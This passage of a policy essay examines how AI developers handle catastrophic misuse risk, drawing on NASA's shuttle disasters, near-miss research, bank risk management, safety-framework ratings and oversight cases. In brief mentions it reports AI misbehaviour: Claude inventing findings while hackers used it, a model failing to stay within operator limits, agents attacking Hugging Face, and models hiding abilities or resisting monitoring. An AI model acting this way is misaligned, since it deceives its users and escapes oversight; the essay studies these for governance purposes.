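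OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. Linking activity across different users is harder, because people share networks and copy popular prompts. Linking users also requires staff to search the data of many innocent people. A reasonable compromise would be to let automated systems compare accounts widely but let staff read conversations only when several signs point to the same group.

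Banned users who return can be hard to detect. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had a system for finding them, but it failed to connect two accounts belonging to one person. A well-funded group that expects bans will make more effort to keep its accounts apart.

### When should misuse reopen the release decision?

Banning a campaign's accounts does not fix the weakness the attackers used. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and started to build earlier warning systems. It did not report limiting access to Claude Code or reconsidering its decision to release the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy offered no obvious way to do either, because even seven months later the policy's thresholds did not cover cyberattacks. Evidence that people were using Claude to break into companies would therefore not change the model's formal risk class.

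OpenAI has a more explicit rule for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. It promises to reassess a model's risks, and update its safety report as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting those risks no longer holds. Its examples are a serious incident, further training that materially changes what the model can do, and new uses or connections to other OpenAI systems that materially increase the risk. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

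OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. The first exception doesn't suit misuse cases, because a campaign can show that the safeguards are much weaker than the company believed even when the model's abilities haven't changed. The rule on serious incidents should cover that case if someone recognises the campaign as a serious incident.

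The person most likely to notice misuse after release is an analyst who has never read the original safety report. When OpenAI records what would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, it could describe some of those conditions as events an analyst would recognise. For example, if a release depended on a classifier blocking detailed help with pathogens, the condition might be three linked accounts obtaining such help in a month. The analyst would only have to count the accounts and send the case to the SAG, without judging whether the whole model was still safe.

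The SAG would also need an answer from someone who can restrict the model. Kwon's staff find the misuse, but the chief executive accepted the risk, unless release decisions have been delegated to Kwon. OpenAI could fix this by sending every case that meets such a condition to both executives and requiring one of them to record, perhaps within a week, whether the release decision still stands.

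## What have other industries learned about labelling a danger as routine?

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 after its managers came to treat a breach of the design rules as ordinary maintenance. Experiments show that people tend to count a lucky escape as a success. In banking, American banks with stronger and more independent risk managers did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, although it is hard to prove that the risk managers were the reason.

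### How falling foam became maintenance

The shuttle took off attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. Pieces of foam could break off and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. The orbiter relied on fragile tiles and panels to survive the heat of re-entry, so NASA's original rules barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the flight. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles.

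According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the orbiter on every flight. With each safe landing, engineers and managers worried less about foam strikes. They began to call the damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning something to repair before the next launch. NASA had several labels for such problems, each with different consequences.

| NASA's label | Meaning | What followed |
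|---|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | A problem that a particular part of NASA had to deal with | That office had to fix it, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch |
| Action | A task, such as finding a cause and proposing a fix | A due date, which could fall after the next launch |
| Out of family | Outside the expected range, or never seen before | NASA and contractor engineers formed a team with defined duties |
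| In family | Seen before, analysed and understood | Less concern |
| Accepted risk | A known danger that NASA could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur | NASA could fly |
| Not a safety-of-flight issue | A known problem that did not threaten the crew or vehicle | NASA could fly |

The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the orbiter's nose joined the tank. When NASA first saw foam missing there in 1983, it declared an anomaly. Managers closed the case before the next flight because technicians had repaired the tiles, and the review papers did not mention fixing the foam.

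In 1992, one NASA office closed a case of foam loss as an accepted risk, while another closed the same case as not a safety issue. Neither label fitted well, because NASA did not understand why the foam came off and there was a real chance it would happen again. Investigators later found that the left ramp lost foam on about 10% of flights.

In October 2002, foam from a ramp on the space shuttle's fuel tank hit one of the booster rockets during a flight of Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had for every earlier foam loss it knew of from that spot. Managers assigned an action instead. The response was due after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped past Columbia's flight. Declaring an anomaly might not have stopped either launch, since NASA had flown with one still open in 1992, but managers would have had to discuss it before Columbia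 took off. The rules didn't require that discussion for an open action, and managers didn't hold one.

The case for flying rested mostly on past success. A manager pointed out in a slide presentation that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office put the chance that the ramp would keep its foam on the next flight at 99%. The office got that figure by leaving out three earlier losses and counting the right-hand ramp, which had never lost any foam.

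### Three requests for a photograph

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

Engineers at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, gave the strike one of the more serious official labels, "out of family", according to a case study by NASA (2011). That label should have led to a team with defined duties under the shuttle managers. Instead, the engineers worked as a Debris Assessment Team that no shuttle manager led, which left them in what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called "a kind of organizational limbo". The label had little effect because nobody carried out the steps that came with it.

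Managers had already decided informally that the strike was not a safety problem, and they passed word of this before any analysis had begun. The debris was compared in a log entry to the piece that fell in October, but that piece had hit a booster, not a wing. A safety official who asked about photographs was told that the event was "in-family", and NASA's most senior safety official left the matter to the shuttle managers.

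The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness. The team discounted the result, partly because the model usually overstated damage in tests with small pieces. But they knew they were guessing, and that the answer depended on exactly where the foam had hit.

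Three requests for images went up by different routes. The head of the photo analysts asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. A contractor manager, speaking for engineers on the debris team, called the head of shuttle integration in Houston. The team's NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed his own engineering department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He went through engineering largely because the mission's managers were not taking part in the team's work. Because the request came by that route, they saw it as something engineers would like rather than something the flight needed.

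On January 22 the first two requests reached the military, which began looking for a way to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had not approved them and asked who wanted the images. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The debris team took the cancellation as a final refusal.

To get the photographs, the engineers had to persuade managers that the damage might be serious, but Rocha had explained in his e-mail that they could barely define the problem without photographs. If managers had instead been required to show that the wing was sound, they would have needed the same photographs.

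Ham had told the team's chief engineering manager that there was little anyone could do about damage during the flight. The investigators disagreed and described a rescue and repair that might have brought the crew home. Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In a synopsis reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the investigators concluded that management practices were as much a cause as the foam.

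### Challenger, Vaughan and her critics

NASA lost Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to prevent this. On earlier flights the gas had eroded the seals without destroying the shuttle, and NASA had taken those flights as evidence of safety. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, objected that the designers had never expected any erosion, and wrote that it was "a clue that something was wrong."

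The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, engineers and managers at NASA examined each case of damage to the seals, found a reason to accept it, and then judged the next case against what they had already accepted. Nobody made a single reckless decision to ignore the seals. The engineers and managers believed they were following the rules throughout, so an inspector looking for rule-breakers would have found very few.

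Critics think this explanation places too little blame on managers. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, argued that cultural explanations understate the role of power. In his view, the people who wanted to launch could overrule those who didn't.

The record on Columbia supports both accounts. Several managers said afterwards that accepting the case for flying had been a serious error, which suggests they had believed it. But Ham attended the review that accepted the case for flying and did not challenge it. While Columbia was in orbit, she reread the slides because a bad argument might delay the next launch, and she wrote, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

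Vaughan's term is also easy to misuse in hindsight, because most organisations tolerate small departures from their rules and most of these never end in disaster. Whether anyone can explain why a departure is harmless is a better test than whether people have grown used to it. NASA could not give such an explanation for the foam after more than twenty years.

### What happens when managers see a threat

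In 1987 the management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson proposed that executives sort new issues into threats and opportunities. Executives see an issue as a threat when they expect a loss and feel little control, and as an opportunity when they expect a gain and feel fairly well in control. After choosing a label, they tend to notice facts that fit it and fill in missing details to match.

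According to the literature review *Strategic Issues*, researchers have used this scheme more than any other to sort such issues. But the idea that labels change how much top executives take part in a decision had no empirical support when Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner took it up in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*. There is better evidence for an earlier step. *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* reports an experiment in which changing an issue's characteristics changed whether managers saw it as a threat or an opportunity.

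Labelling every serious misuse risk a threat could make a company worse at handling new ones. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that threats can make organisations rigid, because leaders take in less information, move decisions to the top and fall back on responses they already know. This may help with a familiar danger, such as a fire in a building where everyone has practised the drill, but it is a poor way to handle a new one. They drew on existing research about people and groups under stress, so their claim about companies is a theory rather than a measured effect.

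When NASA's managers talked about threats, they meant threats to the schedule. The agency had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Charts for NASA's chief listed "schedule threats", and managers responded by cutting tests and planning work over the holidays. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that most of the concern about the foam strike was about the schedule, not the orbiter in flight.

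An AI company could make the same mistake with a dangerous test result a week before a launch. If executives treat the result as a threat to the launch, they will probably look for the quickest acceptable answer. Even if they treat it as a threat to the public, they may exclude the biologist who found the problem because the matter has become sensitive. Senior review should include both the executives and the specialist.

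### Why a lucky escape looks like success

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but, by chance, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students, NASA employees and NASA contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, but participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much better than the one who failed.

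In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on the chance of failure, and told one group about earlier near misses as well. That group was more willing to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure. Better statistics alone may therefore not fix the problem, because a manager can know the correct odds and still be too relaxed about the danger.

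A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied choices about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. The decisions were hypothetical, so the experiments can't show how strong the effect is in a company with real deadlines, where people also have their own reasons to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

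In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the space shuttle Atlantis, exposing its skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later said that the heat might otherwise have burned through. If NASA had recorded only that Atlantis survived the loss of a tile, the record would have been true and reassuring, but it would have left out the alarming fact that the shuttle survived because of which tile it lost.

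A short run of escapes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The bipod ramp is known to have lost foam on six flights before Columbia's last. If each loss had a 20% chance of destroying the orbiter, far more than anyone would accept, the chance of surviving all six would still be 0.8^6, or about 26%. As far as anyone knows, the ramp kept its foam on most of the 112 safe flights NASA cited, so that figure was weaker evidence than it sounded.

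### Stronger risk managers at banks

The space disasters are only two cases, and investigators chose them because they ended badly. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) compared 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The researchers scored each company's risk management with an index based on six facts:

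- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They then looked at "tail risk", which they defined as a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This loss averaged 4.7% over the whole period.

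Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. At the average company, that would cut the loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is useful but would not save a bank that had made a ruinous bet.

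Having a chief risk officer explains little of this. Only 40% of the companies had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, including those that did badly. The companies differed in the officer's rank and pay and in the quality of the directors' oversight. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight separately in place of the full index, and neither reproduced all of its results. An AI company that copied only the job title, or only the committee, would have little reason to expect the benefit.

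The cause of the difference is less clear. Strong risk managers may have restrained the traders, or cautious banks may have both hired strong risk managers and avoided dangerous bets. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by following the same companies over time and by using the changes that other banks of similar size made after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Those changes should not reflect a bank's own appetite for risk. The researchers concluded that changes in appetite could not explain the whole result, but they considered both explanations important and warned readers to be very cautious about the size of the effects during the crisis.

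Banks with high scores seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted more fully for the banks' size. This weakens the simplest explanation, that risk managers protected banks by keeping them out of those securities.

The banks hit hardest by the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years. They did not improve faster than the others, even though they had taken real losses, which are harder to explain away than near misses.

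### What carries over to AI developers

NASA used to close a case once it had repaired the shuttle's tiles, even though the loose foam that damaged them remained a problem. Similarly, in the hypothetical biology case, the analyst bans the suspicious accounts but leaves the weakness in the classifier. A company could keep a case open until someone has either fixed the weakness or explained in writing why it is harmless, and require one or the other before the next major release.

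The lesson about the burden of proof also applies to AI companies. A biologist who thinks a test was too narrow should not have to prove that the model is dangerous before she can get a better test. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 required stronger safeguards unless staff could rule out the danger, which put the burden on the people who wanted to proceed. Companies could apply the same principle to small requests, such as a week of extra laboratory work, by requiring a named executive to either grant each request or record a reason for refusing it. Such a record could have helped Boeing's directors, who waited for managers to bring them safety news.

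When companies review misuse, they can also check whether luck limited the harm. Claude slowed the GTG-1002 hackers down by inventing findings, but this was a fault in the model rather than a safeguard, and a more reliable model wouldn't have it. Reviewers should ask what would have happened if the model had worked perfectly.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Foam hits tiles by chance, whereas an attacker looks for weak points and can change a failed request and try again. Even someone who learns nothing between attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 300 independent attempts against a safeguard that stops 99% of them (1 − 0.99^300). Real attackers learn and share what works. A low rate of past failures is therefore less reassuring for a classifier than for a heat shield. On the other hand, a company can ban attackers or report them to the police.

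AI developers also have far fewer past cases from which to estimate risk. NASA had usable pictures of the ramp from 72 flights, and the bank researchers had about fifteen years of data on dozens of companies. There is no comparable record of catastrophic misuse, so nobody can calculate how often a given weakness leads to mass deaths. But minor incidents are too common for a company with millions of users to examine each one closely, as NASA could have done with its 113 shuttle missions over 22 years. The company has to choose which incidents to examine, and the best candidates are those in which a safeguard failed on a listed danger and only chance or the attacker's incompetence prevented harm.

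AI products also change much faster than the shuttle did. The shuttle's basic design lasted for decades, so its old flights were at least relevant to the next one. An AI company may replace its best model within months, or give an existing model new tools, and a year of safe use is then weak evidence of what people can do with the new system. Staff may still keep the habits they formed with the older model. NASA had a process for updating its hazard analyses when engineers changed a design, but none for updating them when something unexpected happened in flight. AI developers need both, and a decision to treat a kind of misuse as routine should expire when a new model, a new tool or a new method of attack appears.

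## Do the checks on these decisions work?

There is little public evidence that these checks work, at least for catastrophic misuse. No board, trust or safety committee appears to have publicly stopped a release because people might misuse the model. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without clearance from the board it had set up with OpenAI to review such models. But companies disclose so little about these decisions that a check could work well without outsiders knowing.

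### How outsiders grade the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if the treatment was exemplary. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These figures come from the 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in December 2025.

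Governance made up a quarter of the total. Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. The table gives the criteria most relevant to who is responsible for a risk and who checks that person.

| What the researchers looked for | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75%: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Four got at least 50%; xAI and Cohere got 10% |
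| Named risk owners | 75%: Microsoft | Anthropic and NVIDIA got 50%; the other nine got 25% or less |
| An executive risk officer | 75%: Anthropic | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25%; the other eight got 0% |
| A board committee for risk | 90%: OpenAI and Naver | Anthropic got 25%; the other nine got 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50%: Microsoft | Anthropic and G42 got 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI got 10%; the other seven got 0% |

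Companies describe how they make these decisions much better than they describe who is responsible for them. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, but only three did for naming risk owners. Anthropic was one of the three, with 50%, but the researchers couldn't tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer owned the risk or only advised on it.

These gaps should be fairly easy to close. A company that copied the best governance commitments of its peers could score 75%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They suggest that companies have failed to adopt mature practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and auditors. Measuring some of the risks is harder, because nobody yet knows how to do it.

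A high score shows only that a company has promised something. OpenAI's SAG scored 90% as an advisory committee but 50% as a body that can challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight partly because of the SSC, but the score doesn't measure whether the committee has ever changed a decision. Companies may also break their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had committed in its framework to share test results.

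SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came second on governance, with 38%. SaferAI discloses its role and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, including survey answers from the five companies that responded. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four, including xAI, failed.

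Those grades cover a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The panel considered risk ownership under a separate heading, safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential and lets each expert weight the evidence differently, so readers can't tell from a C whether the experts all agreed or were badly split.

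The panel's criticisms are more useful than its letter grades. It wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the SAG, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Google DeepMind made this harder to determine by replacing the three councils in its February 2025 framework with an "appropriate governance function" in the next version, a change Stelling and colleagues recorded.

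For OpenAI, letting board appointees delay a release for a limited time would be a safer fix than simply removing the override.

OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. An employee who intended to misuse the model could therefore have had access to it before the testing was complete. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this order, so its rivals may do the same or worse, and marking down only OpenAI would reward them for not disclosing it.

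### What silence does to a score

Both sets of graders worked mainly from what companies chose to disclose, so a low score may mean that a company said little about a check it already has. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 12% and xAI 16% for governance. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which considered other evidence, gave Google DeepMind a C− and failed xAI. Schuett found in 2023 that big technology companies had internal auditors, and Google DeepMind belongs to such a company. Google DeepMind's 10% for internal audit therefore probably reflects a framework that barely mentions auditors. Outsiders can't tell whether those auditors examine catastrophic risks.

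Still, if a company doesn't disclose who accepted a risk, the public can't hold that person to account, however careful they were. This is partly why the researchers scored only the frameworks. They argue that companies should make such commitments publicly, even if doing so exposes them to legal liability.

The reverse error is also possible. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company with good legal drafters could therefore be rated higher than one with good engineers and a short policy.

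The two assessments also overlap, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks. The institute's own panel did the scoring, but it is not very surprising that both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI first.

Both are also partly out of date. The 2025 study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and the institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. A better way to find out whether a check works is to look at what happened when somebody wanted to release a model and somebody else had doubts.

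### GPT-4 in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI established procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in 2023 as part of a comprehensive review before release. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Reviewers would try to find out what the model could do. This is the right time to look for dangerous abilities, because the company can still withhold the model from outsiders.

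Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge or the board's clearance, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. They report that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

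The companies' public statements don't settle whether the checks work. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had used the joint review for several advanced models, including GPT-4. That could be true even if The New Yorker is right, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its general release in March 2023 but missed the earlier test. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India.

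Windows Central mentions the India test in an article about the events behind Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. It reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected "the allegations", but it is unclear whether this meant the test, the wider claims about Altman or both.

If the account is accurate, the board failed because Microsoft didn't need its approval to act. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in, and OpenAI's objection could not stop the release. A company could prevent this by building the approval into its release system, so that engineers can't release a new model until a reviewer approves it. Many software companies already do something similar by requiring a second engineer to approve code before it reaches users.

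The word "test" may have made the decision seem less important. People inside a company can easily think of a limited trial as a step towards release, with formal review still to come. But the risk of misuse depends on whether strangers can use the model. A safer rule would require review whenever anyone outside the company gets access to a new model, whatever the project is called.

The test took place more than two years before Microsoft published its current kind of safety framework, so it doesn't show that the company ignores that framework. Stelling and colleagues later gave Microsoft the highest score for both risk owners and internal audit. Those scores are for documents, so they are compatible with the reported failure to follow an earlier procedure.

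### Has an oversight body ever stopped a release?

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra concerned alignment, meaning the model's own behaviour, rather than misuse. In September 2026 Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set.

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who decided to shelve the model. The chief executive or a delegate could have done so on the SAG's advice, or the SSC could have used its authority to halt the release. The published facts are therefore consistent with management restraining itself without pressure from directors, or with directors successfully stepping in when management failed to do so.

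There appears to be no public case of an oversight body stopping or delaying a release because of misuse risks. The SSC, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the joint board that Microsoft and OpenAI created have not publicly done so. The restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview and the slowdown on Astra were responses to cyber capabilities, but neither company has credited them to directors or trustees.

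The oversight bodies may still be useful. Only a few models have been dangerous enough to justify a veto, and a chief executive who expects the directors to object may fix the problem before they see it. A committee can also ask for another test or a smaller launch, and outsiders would see only the finished product. In each case, outsiders couldn't distinguish a useful body from one that approved everything it received.

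OpenAI could help outsiders tell these apart by publishing yearly figures, such as how many releases the SSC reviewed before launch, how often it asked for changes and how often it delayed a launch. It could do this without naming the models or revealing dangerous details. If the SSC had asked for changes in four of twelve reviews, the public would have more reason to think its members read the reports than if it had asked for none.

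### Three dismissed employees write to the overseers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff in October 2026. The following week, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, appealed to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that OpenAI had previously encouraged.

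The Indian Express reported that OpenAI denies firing the three for raising concerns. In their letter, they also answer several more specific allegations, which they describe as accounts that are circulating and do not present as OpenAI's formal reasons for the firings.

The most damaging allegation concerns a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. All three deny being the source and say the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such designs.

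Other allegations concern their contacts outside the company. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for that work during the investigation, and that he tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Mikita Balesni talked to other companies about commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

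Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. The letter says she asked for the access to be removed, the IT department failed to do it, and she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three also mention an allegation about a memo for the board. They say OpenAI never raised the allegation with them, so they had no chance to reply.

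This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have evidence about individual employees that it can't publish. Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI might have dismissed the researchers for how they handled information, not for their opinions, and still have left other staff unsure what they may say to outsiders. That uncertainty would weaken oversight whatever the company's motive. A biosecurity specialist who wants a second opinion from an outside laboratory should know whether asking for one could get her fired.

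Their work was mostly about how AI systems behave, not how people misuse them. But the same outside organisations often test for both, and OpenAI relies on monitoring models' reasoning to spot dangerous activity of either kind. Specialists in biological and cyber risks will also have noticed what happened to their colleagues.

Outside graders already had doubts about how OpenAI treats staff who speak up. Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% on this because its framework includes a whistleblower policy but no promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic got 90% for commitments that included anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy, and that even the best companies scored close to zero on how they investigate reports and check that the reporting system works.

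There is some evidence on the other side. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and people don't usually sign such a petition if they expect to be punished for it. But they apparently signed before the dismissals, so the petition is evidence only of the culture at that time, and the letter is about whether that culture has changed.

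The letter does not show how well the oversight bodies respond to a warning, because the three do not describe making a formal complaint to any of these bodies before the dismissals. How these bodies respond now would be a better test. The SSC can require documents from OpenAI's leaders, so it could find out which rules applied to contacts with outsiders and whether anyone had told the three about the allegations. The SAG would be poorly suited to investigate this because OpenAI's leaders appoint its members.

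Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would also protect the company, which could point to a clear rule the next time it dismissed somebody for breaking one. They also ask OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

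Access alone would not make those evaluators an effective check. None of the 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. An evaluator who had the same access as an employee, but was bound by the same confidentiality, could warn the company but not the public. Companies could keep the right to remove dangerous details, such as instructions for an attack, but give up any right to change the conclusions.

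### A specialist joins the committee

OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its nonprofit board and the SSC in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but describes these figures as subjective beliefs without a precise model behind them.

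He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially by improving its safeguards, slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence openly. He writes that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

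His appointment should make the committee harder to mislead, because a director who can read a technical report and notice a missing test relies less on its summary. But one part-time specialist can't examine every launch in detail.

The benefit is less certain for catastrophic misuse. Christiano does not discuss biological weapons or cyberattacks by people in his statement. Expertise in alignment helps a director judge whether a model might hide its abilities during a test, but not whether the model's advice would rescue a failed laboratory experiment. The committee may also spend most of its limited time on loss of control, which one of its members considers urgent, and leave misuse to management. It could avoid this by hiring its own biosecurity and cyber advisers, who would report to the directors and not to the managers whose work they assessed.

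It is too early to judge the appointment by his own standard of externally verifiable results. The researchers' letter arrived within weeks of his joining, and the SSC's handling of it may be the first such result if the committee publishes anything about it.

### How internal audit would work

Internal auditors could tell directors things that managers haven't told them, because the chief audit executive would report directly to the board. In the arrangement Gomez and colleagues describe, this executive proposes an audit plan for the coming months and the board approves it. The auditors choose their subjects by the size of the risk, so they don't have to review every department in turn. Managers still have to cooperate, but they don't decide which of their decisions the auditors will examine.

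The table compares three levels at which an auditor could examine a misuse risk. The ratings are from Gomez and colleagues, who based them on argument rather than trials inside AI companies.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal the model's real abilities, and whether classifiers block harmful answers | Fast, because attackers find new methods | High | High |
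| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may decide, who may override the decision, and whether warnings reach them | Slowly | Low | Low |

In the invented biology case, auditors at the model level would ask whether written planning questions were a fair test of how much the model could help someone in a laboratory. At the system level, they could compare the log of changes to the classifier with the dates of the safety tests, and find that nobody had repeated the tests after the engineer loosened the setting. At the governance level, they would look for the name of whoever had accepted the residual risk and not find one.

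It makes sense to start with governance audits, because they are cheap, barely interfere with releases and stay useful for longer. One would also have suited the India test, since an auditor with a list of every occasion on which outsiders used GPT-4 could have checked it against the joint board's approvals, perhaps in an afternoon. But a company with a dangerous model could still pass a governance audit, so it would eventually need the more expensive kinds of audit too.

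The auditors' access largely determines how much they can discover. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- policies and organisation charts
- internal reports and the design of controls
- staff interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests
- technical material such as logs, model evaluations and code

With only the first kind, an auditor would probably have found nothing wrong with the Deployment Safety Board, which existed and had a procedure. The auditor would have needed records of what Microsoft did and conversations with the staff involved to discover that someone had bypassed the board.

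Giving auditors more access also means more people could leak secrets or be hacked. Gomez and colleagues list ways to limit this risk, including different levels of access for different auditors, a secure room for the most sensitive material, and access that expires after a set time. Few governance audits should require anyone to handle model weights, so a company can begin audits before it has solved the hardest security problems.

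The company also has to choose between its own auditors and an outside firm. Its own staff know the organisation and are easier to trust with secrets, but they may find it hard to criticise people who influence their careers. Outsiders are usually more independent but see less. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. For example, the executive could hire a microbiologist for a month for an audit of biological safeguards, rather than keep one on the permanent staff.

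Audits are hard to time because AI companies move much faster than most organisations with internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A yearly audit would therefore arrive after roughly three new models, when its findings about the first might have little practical use. A company could audit its decision-making once a year, check the main safeguards with each major model and order a quick review after a serious incident. More frequent audits would take staff away from the safety work that the auditors are supposed to protect.

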